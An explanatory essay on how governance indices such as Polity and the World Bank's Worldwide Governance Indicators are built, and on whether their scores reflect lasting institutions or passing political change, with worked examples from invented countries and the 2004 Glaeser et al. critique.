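# Do Governance Indices Measure Lasting Institutions or Short-Term Political Change, and How Should AI Governance Be Scored?

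## What a governance index is, and what it means for an arrangement to last

A governance index scores the quality of government in different countries, and its publisher usually updates it every year. Most are composite indices, which combine several indicators (measured items such as the independence of the courts) into a single number. The best known include the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and *Freedom in the World*, from the American organisation Freedom House. Gisselquist (2013), in *Evaluating governance indexes*, puts the number of such projects and databases at more than 100. Governments act on some of them. For example, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses four of the World Bank's six indicators when deciding which countries qualify for its money. In the past few years, researchers have begun to score artificial intelligence (AI) governance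 in the same way, rating countries on their AI laws and regulators, and companies on how they handle the risks of their own systems.

To judge whether a high score on a governance index means that a country's good government will last, readers need to know how the publisher arrived at the score and what makes an arrangement last.

### From indicators to a score

The standard manual for building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its first step is to define what the index should measure. In *Developing and evaluating governance indexes* (2014), a revised version of an earlier paper, Gisselquist complains that many producers skip this step and let their list of indicators define governance.

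The indicators come from national statistics, experts' ratings of countries they know, surveys of business people, and staff who read laws or human rights reports and score them against a protocol. An index that relies on the judgments of experts, firms or households is called a perception-based measure.

Years of schooling and an expert's mark out of seven do not add up to anything, so the publisher next puts every indicator on a common scale. This step is normalisation. The commonest method, min-max, uses the formula

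I = (x − min) / (max − min)

where x is the country's raw value and min and max are the two ends of the scale. The result lies between 0 and 1, and many publishers multiply it by 100. A good deal depends on where the ends come from. Suppose they are the lowest and highest values in this year's data, 20 and 80. A country with a raw value of 60 gets 67 out of 100. Next year the leading country reaches 100, and the same raw value of 60 is now worth 50. The country has lost 17 points without doing anything.

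The OECD therefore advises publishers to recalculate the old scores whenever new data move the ends of the scale. Otherwise, a difference between two years' scores may reflect a change of method instead of a change in the country. Fixed ends avoid this problem. The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index (HDI) measures health, education and income rather than governance, but its formula is short and public. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the ends for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years, whatever the best and worst countries achieve that year.

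Then come weights and aggregation, the rule that combines the indicators. Most publishers use a weighted arithmetic mean:

S = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

The weights w sum to 1. There are statistical methods for choosing them, but the OECD regards weights as value judgments whichever method produces them. The choice can matter a lot. In the OECD's worked example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts set by comparing indicators in pairs. Equal weights are not neutral either, because an index with three indicators for the existence of laws and one for their enforcement then gives the existence of laws three quarters of the total weight.

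The alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies where the arithmetic mean adds:

S = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × Iₙ^wₙ

Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, both score 62 on a governance index in the first year. In the second year, nothing changes in Belmar. Arden passes many new laws and doubles its regulator's budget, but its government stops obeying the courts.

| | Laws | Regulator | Courts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
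|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden, year 1 | 63 | 63 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Arden, year 2 | 90 | 90 | 6 | 62 | 36.5 |
| Belmar, both years | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

When Arden's courts collapse, its score does not change under the arithmetic mean but falls by 25 points under the geometric mean. The geometric mean also changes incentives, because a government that wants a better score gains most by repairing its weakest area.

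UNDP switched the HDI from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers this arguably the most significant innovation in measurement in that year's report. The choice makes little difference for many countries. For example, Benin's 2023 indices of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income have a geometric mean of 0.515 and an arithmetic mean of 0.525. The difference is larger when one index is far below the others.

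The geometric mean still lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, though the strength must be larger than under an arithmetic mean. It also fails when any indicator is zero, because the whole score then becomes zero. For designers who think that no number of good laws can make up for the loss of the courts, the OECD finds neither mean suitable and suggests methods that compare countries in pairs, indicator by indicator.

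### Constraint, practice and durability

Economists who study government usually say that the indicators should capture "institutions", and they usually take their definition from the economic historian Douglass North. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) quotes North's 1981 description of institutions as "a set of rules, compliance procedures, and moral and ethical behavioral norms" meant to constrain what individuals do. *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993) divides them into formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal constraints such as conventions, and the way people enforce both. Institutions in this sense are the rules of the game and organisations are the players, so a regulator is a player and the statute that fixes its powers is one of the rules.

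The word "constrain" excludes policies that a ruler is free to reverse. A dictator who leaves private property alone but could seize it tomorrow has made a choice, whereas a government that would lose in court if it tried to seize property is under a constraint. If owners are equally safe this year in both countries, an index of how safe they are will give both the same score. Glaeser and colleagues base much of their critique of the indices then in use on this difference.

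Rules on paper (*de jure*) also differ from rules in practice (*de facto*). In *Institutional Clusters*, Jellema and Roland sort the available datasets partly by this distinction. A group of legal datasets by the economist Andrei Shleifer and various co-authors mostly records whether a law exists, not how well it works. Freedom House counts both law and practice. The Ibrahim Index of African Governance concentrates on results and leaves out measures of formal rules, according to its publisher.

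Neither indicators of written rules nor indicators of practice isolate constraints that work. A score for written rules stays high even when a government ignores them, though a law that nobody enforces protects nobody. Scoring practice addresses this problem, but the score also rises whenever a ruler behaves well, whether or not anything obliges the ruler to do so.

A constraint that works may still be short-lived. Glaeser and colleagues argue that constraints must be reasonably permanent to count as institutions, because people who dislike a passing constraint can change it. A durable arrangement is a rule, body or procedure that constrains those in charge and is likely to survive a change of leaders or incentives. An executive order that every agency obeys until the next president repeals it on the first day in office is a working constraint, but it is not durable.

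*Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (Roland, 2004) offers a rough guide to which arrangements are likely to last. Social norms are slow-moving. They change little by little, largely because nobody has the authority to change them by decision. Political institutions are fast-moving, and can stay the same for decades and then change almost overnight. Legal systems lie in between. A parliament can replace a single law in a day, but whether people obey and enforce it depends on habits and expectations that a vote can't change.

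Roland compares the relation between norms and political systems to an earthquake. Pressure builds as norms slowly drift away from the political system, until the system changes suddenly. Some norms change faster, and Roland gives the example of tolerance of smoking, which changed quickly by historical standards. Still, anyone who scores governance can use the distinction by checking whether some person or body could undo an arrangement with a single decision.

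### Four reasons for a score to move

If some arrangements move slowly and others fast, a yearly score will contain both, along with whatever the publisher's own procedures add. A simple way to write this down is

score = slow-moving part + passing political change + change of method + error

The slow-moving part covers norms, established legal practice and rules that are hard to repeal. Passing political change covers things a particular government does that its successor could easily reverse. When such a change moves the score and later fades, the result is a short-term swing, but it reflects a real change in the country. The other two terms can move the score even when nothing in the country has changed. A change of method is any change the publisher makes to the indicators, scale, weights or formula, and error includes faulty data, poor samples and experts' misjudgments.

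Any of the last three can cause a fall of 10 points. Corvia, a third invented country, is scored as the arithmetic mean of four equally weighted indicators.

| | Laws | Regulator | Courts | Parliament's control of the executive | Added indicator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | – | 70 |
| Passing political change | 80 | 70 | 70 | 20 | – | 60 |
| Change of method | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
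| Error | 80 | 30 | 70 | 60 | – | 60 |

In the row for passing political change, a new president governs by decree and bypasses parliament, and the next president stops doing this. In the row for a change of method, the publisher adds an indicator on which Corvia has always been weak. Last year's score, recalculated with all five indicators, is also 60, so the fall disappears. In the row for error, a researcher misreads a report about the regulator and enters 30 instead of 70, which the following edition corrects. A newspaper would report the same fall in Corvia's score in all three cases.

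The slow-moving part can also lose 10 points. If each of Corvia's indicators slips by one point a year, the score falls 10 points in ten years. This may be the most serious of the four cases, but it is the least likely to make news, because a one-point fall is easy to mistake for measurement error.

*Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) measures the terms for method and error in the HDI between 1990 and 2006. UNDP used three different formulas in that period, and the paper applies each to the same revised data so that any difference comes from the formula alone. To isolate data errors, it compares the figures UNDP first published for a given year with those it published later for the same year. In 2000, UNDP gave Portugal's HDI for 1975 as 0.73. By 2006 the figure for 1975 had become 0.79, a rise of six points on a 100-point scale.

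Wolff and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of the data error ranges from 0.03 for the United States to 0.11 for Niger, and a country could expect to be nine places away from its published rank. The error is largest in countries with the poorest statistics. It also matters outside research, because the drug company Merck set its discounts by HDI category, with up to 90% off for countries in the "low" group and 75% for those in the "medium" group.

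Publishers can deal with much of this themselves by recalculating old editions and reporting margins of error. Separating the slow-moving part from passing political change is harder. When a government sidelines its parliament, nobody yet knows whether the next government will restore it. Passing changes can also become lasting because, as Roland notes, fast-moving institutions influence the norms beneath them. Readers can use the decomposition to work out what to ask about a fall in a score, but they can't answer those questions from the score alone.

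### Steady scores and volatile ones

Looking at the record may not resolve this difficulty, because a score can stay the same for twenty years and still describe an arrangement that won't last. In Roland's account, political change tends to be rare and abrupt where a few people hold power, and more frequent and gradual where many share it. England's kings had to share power with feudal lords, and the English political system adjusted step by step over centuries. France's absolute monarchy left little room for adjustment until the revolution of 1789. A yearly index of the checks on the French king would have barely changed for generations and given no warning of the revolution.

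Scores can also hold steady because of how they are calculated. Arden's arithmetic mean did not move while its courts collapsed. The HDI does not count income above $75,000 a head, a ceiling nine countries exceeded in 2023, so a country far above it could become much poorer before its income index fell. A steady score may reflect a strong constraint, a ruler who has not yet changed course, or an indicator that has reached the end of its scale. A level score, which rates how strong an arrangement is now, cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would require a durability score, which rates how likely the arrangement is to remain in force.

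An index can be volatile and still be accurate. Jellema and Roland call the common aggregate measures of institutions "suspiciously volatile", and the suspicion is fair if someone presents the measure as a gauge of deep and lasting rules. But if a country alternates between elected governments and juntas, an index that scores it 80, 30, 80, 30 over four editions is working properly. A neighbour that scores 55 in all four editions has the same average but a very different political life. A publisher who smoothed both series to make them look more "institutional" would remove the clearest sign that the first country's arrangements do not last.

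## Polity and the 2004 critique: scores that followed the last election

The best-known dispute over a volatile governance score concerns Polity, a dataset that political scientists built in the 1970s to compare how states exercise authority. Economists adopted its score for the limits on a country's ruler as a measure of institutions. In 2004 Glaeser and colleagues objected that this score mostly reflected what had happened at the last election. If they were right, readers could learn something about the present government from a high score, but very little about the next one.

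Polity covers independent countries with at least 500,000 people and goes back to 1800, according to *The Polity Project*, an overview by the Center for Systemic Peace, the American research group that runs the index. The headline score runs from −10 (a hereditary monarchy) to +10 (a consolidated democracy). It combines six indicators of how leaders gain office, what limits them and how freely others can compete with them. The indicator of limits on leaders, "constraints on the executive", is scored from 1 to 7.

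### How Polity scores limits on rulers

The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual* defines four of the seven steps and leaves the even numbers for cases in between.

| Score | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited authority | The ruler ignores the constitution, dismisses the legislature at will or repeatedly governs by decree |
| 3 | Slight to moderate limits | The legislature blocks some of the ruler's acts, or the courts are independent |
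| 5 | Substantial limits | The legislature often changes or defeats the ruler's proposals and sometimes refuses money |
| 7 | Parity or subordination | The legislature starts most important laws, or chooses the government and can remove it |

The limits can come from a ruling party, a council of nobles or an army as well as from a parliament, which is why Mao's China scored 3 and Pinochet's Chile only 1.

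None of these definitions mentions elections. Under the manual's rules, a new leader, including one who arrives by coup, should not change the score if the pattern of authority stays the same. But elections can affect scores indirectly, because coders look at what rulers and legislatures do, and an election can change that at once. In the manual's example of France, Charles de Gaulle governed with only slight to moderate limits on his power. François Mitterrand had to share power with an opposition prime minister after his opponents won a majority in parliament. France's score rose, although the constitution of the Fifth Republic was still in force.

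A score of 7 does not imply stability either. The manual lists chronic cabinet instability as one sign of a 7, because a parliament that keeps bringing down governments clearly has power over them.

Coders also find executive constraints the hardest indicator to score. To check the scores for 1999, the project compared new codes for 148 countries that had not changed regime with codes from an earlier round. On the combined scale, 74 countries had identical scores, 57 differed by one or two points and 17 by more. Executive constraints caused the most disagreements, usually of one point and sometimes of two. According to the manual, this is because limits on power emerge from practice over time and are hard to gauge at any single moment. A one-point change from one year to the next may therefore be error, though a five-point change almost certainly isn't.

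### Choices that look like constraints

By 2004 many economists had concluded that limits on government cause economic growth. Their evidence was that countries with better institutional scores had grown faster. Glaeser and colleagues replied that this evidence supports the conclusion only if the scores measure lasting limits.

The 2004 critique uses the two Koreas to illustrate the problem. Between 1950 and 1980, North Korea averaged 1.71 on executive constraints and South Korea 2.16, so the rulers of both countries had almost unlimited power. South Korea's dictators chose to protect private property and North Korea's did not. By 1980, income per head was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. South Korean property owners were much safer because of their rulers' policy rather than constraints on their rulers' power.

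Glaeser and colleagues show that scores for the safety of property do not separate a policy of respecting property from a constraint that requires the government to respect it. Their example is the *International Country Risk Guide*, a set of ratings for international investors. One of its indicators rates the risk that a government will confiscate or nationalise property, on a scale where 10 is the safest. In 1984 the ten safest countries included Singapore and the Soviet Union.

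| | 1982 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1 | 9 |
| Libya | 1.5 | 9 |
| Syria | 1.5 | 9 |
| Average of all countries | 5 | 9 |

Glaeser and colleagues knew of no significant new constraints on the leaders of Iran, Libya or Syria, but the ratings rose after these leaders had refrained from confiscation for some years. The average rating also rose, which the paper links to the worldwide success of free-market policies, so half of Iran's eight-point gain matches a change that happened almost everywhere. By 1997 the median country scored 9.5, which left the scale little room to distinguish a country with strong courts from one whose dictator was leaving investors alone.

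Such a rating may be useful to an investor who wants to know whether a government will seize a factory next year, but it becomes misleading when a researcher treats it as evidence of a constraint on the government. Glaeser and colleagues make the same objection to the World Bank's government effectiveness indicator, which ranked Singapore first at the time.

### Haiti's swings

Polity is harder to criticize because its designers set out to measure constraints. Glaeser and colleagues call it probably the best of the commonly used measures, but they still criticize it, using Haiti as their main example.

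| Years | Executive constraints | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1989 | 1 | Dictators |
| 1990 | 6 | Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidential election |
| 1991–1993 | 1 | The army, after a coup |
| 1994–1998 | 6, then up to 7 | Aristide and then his party |
| 2000–2001 | 3 | Aristide's party, after disputed elections |

Argentina's scores moved in a similar way. They were lowest under the generals and highest after elections, even when the elected leaders undermined the legislature and the courts.

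The score for 1990 supports the critique even more than the paper points out. Each year's score describes the regime in place on 31 December. *Government of Haiti*, a profile by the Swedish conflict research programme UCDP, records that the army deposed Aristide in 1991. Refworld's *Countries at the Crossroads 2004* (2004) puts his time in office before the September coup at seven and a half months, so he must have taken office in February 1991. Haiti's 6 for 1990 therefore describes a date when he had won an election but had not yet governed, and its 1 for 1991 describes a date after the coup. No yearly score describes the months when he was in power.

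Other swings look more accurate. In January 1999 President René Préval declared that the legislators' terms had expired and began ruling by decree, according to Infoplease's *Haiti*. The manual lists rule by decree as a sign of unlimited authority, so a fall to 3 was, if anything, too small. In the 2000 parliamentary elections, officials counted only the votes for the four leading candidates, and Aristide's party won an overwhelming majority in both houses. A legislature elected this way was unlikely to restrain a president from the same party. Refworld's survey also finds that Haiti had not sustained more than minimal standards in the rule of law. Haiti's constraints on the president were probably as fragile as the scores suggest.

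Haiti's 7 in the 1990s, the same score as India and Botswana, is harder to defend. Aristide had returned in 1994 with the help of a US-led military intervention, and UN peacekeepers replaced most of the American troops in 1995. Even if the president did answer to the legislature in those years, the arrangement depended partly on foreign soldiers who would eventually leave, which a level score does not record.

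### Three tests on many countries

A few striking countries cannot settle whether a measure is generally volatile. Glaeser and colleagues therefore ran three tests on larger samples.

In the first, Glaeser and colleagues took scores at five-year intervals between 1960 and 2000 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They then measured how far each country's scores typically strayed from its own average (the within-country standard deviation). This was 18.5% of the scale for executive constraints, or about 1.1 points on the original seven-point scale, and 10.3% for the average years of schooling among people over 25. They conclude that if constancy is a sign of depth, education is "deeper" than political institutions.

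But a standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the scores. Suppose one country scores 0 five times and then 1 four times, because it became a democracy and remained one. Another alternates between 0 and 1 throughout. Both have five zeros and four ones, so they have the same standard deviation, about 50%. The test counts a single lasting transition as heavily as forty years of coups and elections. This is a serious limitation because many countries became democracies around 1990.

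The second test asks whether a country's position in 1960 predicted its position in 2000. For 50 countries, Glaeser and colleagues estimated the equation

score in 2000 = a + b × (score in 1960) + error

where b shows how much of a gap between two countries in 1960 was still there forty years later.

| | b | Share of the differences in 2000 that 1960 explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 1.18 | 73% |
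| Executive constraints | 0.27 | 9% |
| Polity democracy score | 0.31 | 10% |
| Polity autocracy score | 0.18 | 7% |

If one country scored 7 in 1960 and another scored 1, the equation predicts a gap of only 1.6 points in 2000. This is mean reversion, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average. Errors in the original scores produce some of it, but errors of one or two points are too small to lower the coefficient b from near 1 to 0.27.

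Mean reversion also appears over shorter periods. In another set of regressions, a country whose executive constraints score was above or below its own norm moved about 57% of the way back to that norm within five years. Such estimates exaggerate the reversion when each country has only a few observations, and here none had more than nine. Even if the true figure were much lower, a good score would be a weak guide to the score two elections later.

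Defenders of Polity can object that the average schooling of adults is bound to change slowly, because it changes only as older people die and younger ones join the group. Over five years, most people over 25 are the same people as before. This objection weakens the first test. It weakens the second less, because by 2000 the only survivors of the 1960 group were over 65, and the gaps between countries had still not closed. Schooling matters here mainly for the argument about growth. Whatever the figure for schooling, the figures of 0.27 and 9% show that the political scores of 1960 were poor predictors of those of 2000.

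The low persistence of Polity scores does not show that the scores were wrong. According to the Polity IV Project, nearly all the democratic experiments in newly independent countries during the Cold War gave way to autocracy within a few years. Another wave of countries became more democratic in the 1990s. Even an accurate measure of political practice would have shown low persistence over this period.

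### What constitutions add

For the third test, Glaeser and colleagues compared the scores with written rules. They measured judicial independence by how long top judges stay in office and whether court decisions count as a source of law. They measured constitutional review by judges' power to examine laws and the number of hurdles to amending the constitution. The other two measures cover proportional representation, in which parties win seats according to their share of the vote, and winner-take-all elections.

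| Correlation with | Judicial independence | Constitutional review | Proportional representation | Winner-take-all elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive constraints | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| Expropriation risk | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.19 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.20 |

The three scores on the left correlate much more strongly with each other (0.63 to 0.83) than with the constitutional measures. In their introduction, Glaeser and colleagues call the two groups uncorrelated, but nine of the twelve correlations between them are statistically significant. Their later phrase, "barely correlated", is more accurate. Judicial independence has a correlation of 0.35 with executive constraints, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation in them.

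Timing may explain part of the weakness. The two judicial measures describe the rules in 1995, while the executive constraints score is an average from 1960 to 2000. A country that set up independent courts in 1990 after three decades of dictatorship would score well on the judicial measures but have a low average for executive constraints.

The larger difficulty is that constitutional text may not bind anyone. Polity's coders give a 1 to a ruler who ignores the constitution, so a country with excellent rules on paper can correctly receive the worst score. Glaeser and colleagues accept that written rules differ greatly from what happens in practice, and conclude from this that reformers may achieve little by rewriting them. The test is good evidence that Polity's score and constitutional text measure different things, but it does not show which would better predict whether a constraint survives.

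### Starting scores and long-run averages

A defender of the scores can concede that a single year is a poor measure and use an average over thirty or forty years instead. This should even out the effects of elections and coups and leave something close to a country's lasting constraints. Economists who found that institutions cause growth often used such averages.

The estimated link between executive constraints and growth depends on which years' scores are used. Glaeser and colleagues compared growth between 1960 and 2000 with executive constraints, controlling for climate and for income and schooling in 1960. When they used the average score for the whole period, each additional point was associated with 0.21 percentage points more growth a year, and the relationship was statistically significant. Using only the 1960 score reduced the figure to 0.08, which was not significant.

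South Korea helps explain the difference. Its rulers faced few limits for most of the years before 1980, and its economy grew quickly under them. It became a democracy after 1980, so its average score for the whole period includes good scores that came after much of the growth. If countries tend to improve their institutions as they become richer, an average score will be related to growth even when constraints on rulers did nothing to cause it. A starting score avoids this problem, since growth in the 1970s cannot have changed a score from 1960.

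Starting scores have the opposite weakness. If a country's constraints in 1960 lasted only three years, its 1960 score will be a poor guide to the limits its rulers faced over the next forty, and any true effect will look smaller than it is. The estimate of 0.08 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.24, so the data do not rule out an effect as large as the 0.21 estimated from the averages.

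Glaeser and colleagues tried to address both problems by averaging each country's score over one decade and comparing that average with growth in the next. The averages did not predict growth. This is their best answer to the defence, because averaging evens out single years and the scores predate the growth they are compared with. Their other answers are weaker. They point out that the yearly scores are volatile, but a long average is meant to remove volatility. They also note that the scores correlate weakly with constitutional rules, but this may only show that the rules did not bind.

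### The dispute over growth

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had already tried a different way around the problem. In papers from 2001 and 2002, they looked for factors that shaped institutions long before modern growth began, including the death rate among European settlers in the colonies. They argued that Europeans stayed in large numbers where they survived and brought limits on government with them, but that colonial powers set up arbitrary rule in places where settlers died and took what they could from the local population.

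Settler deaths predict modern executive constraints, with a correlation of −0.54, but they predict years of schooling in 2000 better, at −0.73. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that what the settlers brought was their own knowledge and education. When they used settler deaths and the origin of each country's legal system to predict both schooling and constraints, only schooling had a significant relationship with income. However, the predicted values for the two correlated at 0.82, so the method could hardly separate their effects. Glaeser and colleagues warn against pushing these results too far.

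Acemoglu and Robinson returned to the question with Francisco Gallego in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014). They used historical causes of differences in schooling, including the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century. The effect of institutions on income remained, but the effect of schooling shrank to roughly the size found in studies of individual wages.

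*From Education to Democracy?* (2005), by Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared, also challenged the claim that education improves institutions. Glaeser and colleagues had found that countries with more schooling saw larger rises in executive constraints over the next five years. Their regressions allowed for permanent differences between countries but not for worldwide trends, and both schooling and democracy were spreading in this period. The 2005 paper controlled for the common trend as well as the permanent differences, and found no evidence that countries whose education rose became more democratic.

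These replies considerably weaken the claim that schooling comes first, but they offer much less support for the yearly scores. Acemoglu and his co-authors relied on long averages and colonial-era events, and a country's score in any one year can still depend on who holds office even when its institutions have deep historical roots.

### Polity's own measure of durability

Polity also contains a variable called DURABLE, which counts the years since a country's last regime change and resets to zero when the combined score moves by three points within three years. Haiti's rise from 1 to 6 on executive constraints is enough by itself to reset the count, because it removes three autocracy points and adds three democracy points, raising the combined score by six. A reader who saw Haiti's 7 next to a count of three or four years would have had good reason to treat it differently from India's.

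The count still measures only an arrangement's age. It would have been very high for the French monarchy in 1788, a year before the Revolution. It also misses slow decline, since a country that loses one point every two years never moves three points within three years. The kind of durability score described in the previous section would need information about what could end an arrangement, such as how many people would have to agree to repeal it.

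The 2004 tests cannot be cleanly repeated with later Polity data. The manual describes the older scores as "artificially smoothed" because coders left out minor fluctuations, which scores from the 1990s onwards may include. Recent years can therefore look more volatile partly because the method changed. Coders also treat scores as tentative for up to five years after a regime change. They have lowered many scores from the early 1990s, when they trusted new governments' promises of democracy too much.

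The next version, Polity5, extends the public data to 2018. Its initial release contained revised scores for 76 of the 167 countries, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Research and Development*. Regular updates then stopped. According to the Center, US government funding ended in February 2020, after a consultant to the programme that paid for Polity had developed an algorithm to produce the scores automatically. The Center has continued to score some countries, and its more recent codes still follow the political calendar. In its *United States*, executive constraints rise from 4 to 7 on inauguration day in 2021 and fall from 7 to 1 on inauguration day in 2025.

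## The Worldwide Governance Indicators: perceptions, margins of error and a changed method

A Polity score depends on a few coders and can jump on the day a new president takes office. Scores in the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) rarely jump, because each one averages ratings from several organisations. The Bank publishes a margin of error with every score, and most changes fall within that margin, even over twenty years. In December 2025 the Bank revised its method and recalculated every score back to 1996.

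### What the six indicators combine

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method. The indicators cover more than 200 economies, and the World Bank does not merge them into a single score.

| Indicator | What it covers | One of its items |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | Elections, media freedom, oversight of government | Public confidence in the honesty of elections |
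| Political stability | Risk of violent or unconstitutional change | Experts' ratings of terrorism |
| Government effectiveness | Public services and the civil service | Satisfaction with roads |
| Regulatory quality | Rules for private business | Time managers spend dealing with regulations |
| Rule of law | Courts, police, contracts, property, crime | Whether the person surveyed has been assaulted or mugged |
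| Control of corruption | Bribery and capture of the state by private interests | Share of firms that expect to give officials gifts |

The Bank takes these data from existing sources rather than collecting them. It uses more than 400 items from 35 sources: 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 sets of expert ratings. One source is the *International Country Risk Guide*, the ratings for investors that Glaeser and colleagues criticized in 2004.

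The Worldwide Governance Indicators mostly measure how citizens, firms and experts think government works in practice. The rule of law indicator, which the Global Index on Responsible AI also uses, combines ratings of constraints on government, such as judicial independence, with ratings of other conditions, such as crime. A fall in crime can therefore raise the score even if it is no easier to win a court case against the government.

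### From noisy ratings to a score

The Bank first puts each item on a scale from 0 to 1. It then averages the items from the same source, so each source supplies one rating per indicator however many items it has. If a source publishes only every few years, the Bank repeats its latest rating until a new one appears.

The ratings are still not comparable at this stage, because one organisation may mark generously and another may use only the top half of its scale. The Bank combines them with an unobserved components model, which treats each rating as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly:

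rating = α + β × (g + ε)

Here g is the country's true quality of governance and ε is the source's error. Each source has its own α, for how generously it scores countries, and its own β, for how widely it spreads them out. The variance of each source's error is σ², which the Bank estimates from how closely the source agrees with the others.

Subtracting α and dividing by β puts all the ratings on a common scale, on which most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5. The score is a weighted average of these rescaled ratings. The weight of source k and the standard error of the score are

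w(k) = (1/σ²(k)) / (1 + Σ 1/σ²)

standard error = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

where Σ adds up all the sources that cover the country. Sources that agree more with the rest have a smaller σ² and weigh more. The 1 in the formulas pulls the score towards the world average, and the pull is strongest for countries with few sources. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within 1.64 standard errors of the score. The Bank publishes this range as the margin of error.

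Suppose that three sources cover an invented country, Dorland, and that the world average is zero.

| | Error variance | Weight | Rescaled rating, year 1 | Rescaled rating, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Source B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Source C | 1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Dorland's score | | | 0.46 | 0.02 |

In year 1 the plain average of the ratings is 0.13. The score is higher because source C has only a quarter of the weight of A or B. The score's fall of 0.44 in year 2 looks serious but is not significant under a rule of thumb in the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which treats a change as not significant if the ranges for the two years overlap. The standard error is 0.32 and the margin of error is ±0.52, so the ranges are −0.06 to 0.98 in year 1 and −0.50 to 0.54 in year 2. Dorland's score would have to fall by more than 1.04 for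 the ranges not to overlap.

The World Bank puts the margin of error for a country with one source at about twice that for a country with five. If all sources are equally precise, this implies that each has an error variance of about one third. The typical country has about nine sources, which would give it a margin of ±0.31. Its score would then have to change by more than 0.62, about an eighth of the usual range, for the old and new margins not to overlap.

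This rule is so strict that readers who follow it will miss some real changes. If the errors in the two years are independent, a direct test of the difference at the same 90% level requires a change of only 0.44. The threshold is lower still if a source's error for a country is the same every year, because subtracting one year's score from the other's cancels that error out.

The margins can also be too narrow, because the model assumes that different sources make independent errors. If experts at five organisations read the same reports about a scandal and all overreact, the model treats their agreement as a sign of precision. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who then ran the indicators, replied in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project: Answering the Critics* (2007) that related sources were unlikely to make exactly the same errors, and that sources may agree because they are right.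 But even partly shared errors are enough to make the margins too narrow.

### How many changes are significant

Jiang and colleagues compared scores for 2004 and 2024 using the rule about overlapping ranges. Across the six indicators, about 7% of countries improved significantly and about 6% declined significantly. Significant declines were most common in voice and accountability (about 12% of countries) and rule of law (about 8%), and rarest in government effectiveness (about 0.5%). The World Bank puts the total share of countries with significant changes over two decades at about 14%, and notes that most year-to-year changes are too small to be significant.

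The indicators are much better for telling countries apart. In 2024, more than 60% of country pairs had ranges that did not overlap.

The WGI look steadier than Polity partly because of their method, so this record may not show that they measure something lasting. A change that fails the test may still be real. Averaging many sources smooths out sudden moves by any one of them. Repeating old ratings also smooths the scores, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The Asian Barometer, for example, surveys countries every three to five years. If a government takes control of the courts just after one of these surveys, the old answers will count in the country's score until the next one.

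Some sudden events affect the scores. The United States' political stability score fell between 2000 and 2002. The World Bank attributes this to greater fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not to any change in the American political process.

### Whether economic growth colours the ratings

Raters may think better of a government when the economy is booming. In a 2007 article in the *Journal of Politics*, Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued that the government effectiveness indicator suffers from this "halo effect". They compared countries with similar income, education and population, and found that those whose economies had grown faster in the previous two years had better scores.

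Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006) wrote a reply for the same issue, *Growth and Governance*. They repeated the test for all six indicators in seven different years, running 42 regressions in total, and then tried variations of the test.

| Version of the test | Link between recent growth and scores |
|---|---|
| Kurtz and Schrank's version, about 100 countries | Significantly positive in 32 of 42 regressions |
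| Logarithm of income, and school enrolment instead of the adult population's education, about 150 countries | Significantly positive in 6 of 42, significantly negative in 7 |
| Kurtz and Schrank's version with growth over the previous 20 years added, government effectiveness only | Significantly positive in 1 of 5 |

The second version shows that the original finding is fragile, but not why, because Kaufmann and colleagues changed the income measure, the education measure and the sample at the same time.

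Kaufmann and colleagues added 20-year growth because good government may itself cause growth. A country that has had a competent government for decades will probably have grown well over both the long and the short term, and it will deserve its good score. Recent growth would then go with high scores even if raters ignored it. With 20-year growth included, the estimated effect of recent growth shrank but stayed positive in all five years.

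Twenty years of strong growth could sway raters just as two years could, so Kaufmann and colleagues turned to a measure of how professional a country's civil service is, which Kurtz and Schrank had praised as free of such bias. This measure was also higher in countries with strong long-run growth. The result supports the idea that growth and good government really do go together, but the regression covered only 31 countries.

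Even if Kurtz and Schrank were right, recent growth would have only a modest effect on scores. Using Kurtz and Schrank's version of the test, Kaufmann and colleagues attribute between 1.6% and 5.6% of the differences in government effectiveness between countries to recent growth. In 2002, the year with the largest coefficient on growth, each extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with a score about 0.06 higher. A country growing five points faster than another would score about 0.29 higher, slightly less than the ±0.31 margin of error for a country with nine sources.

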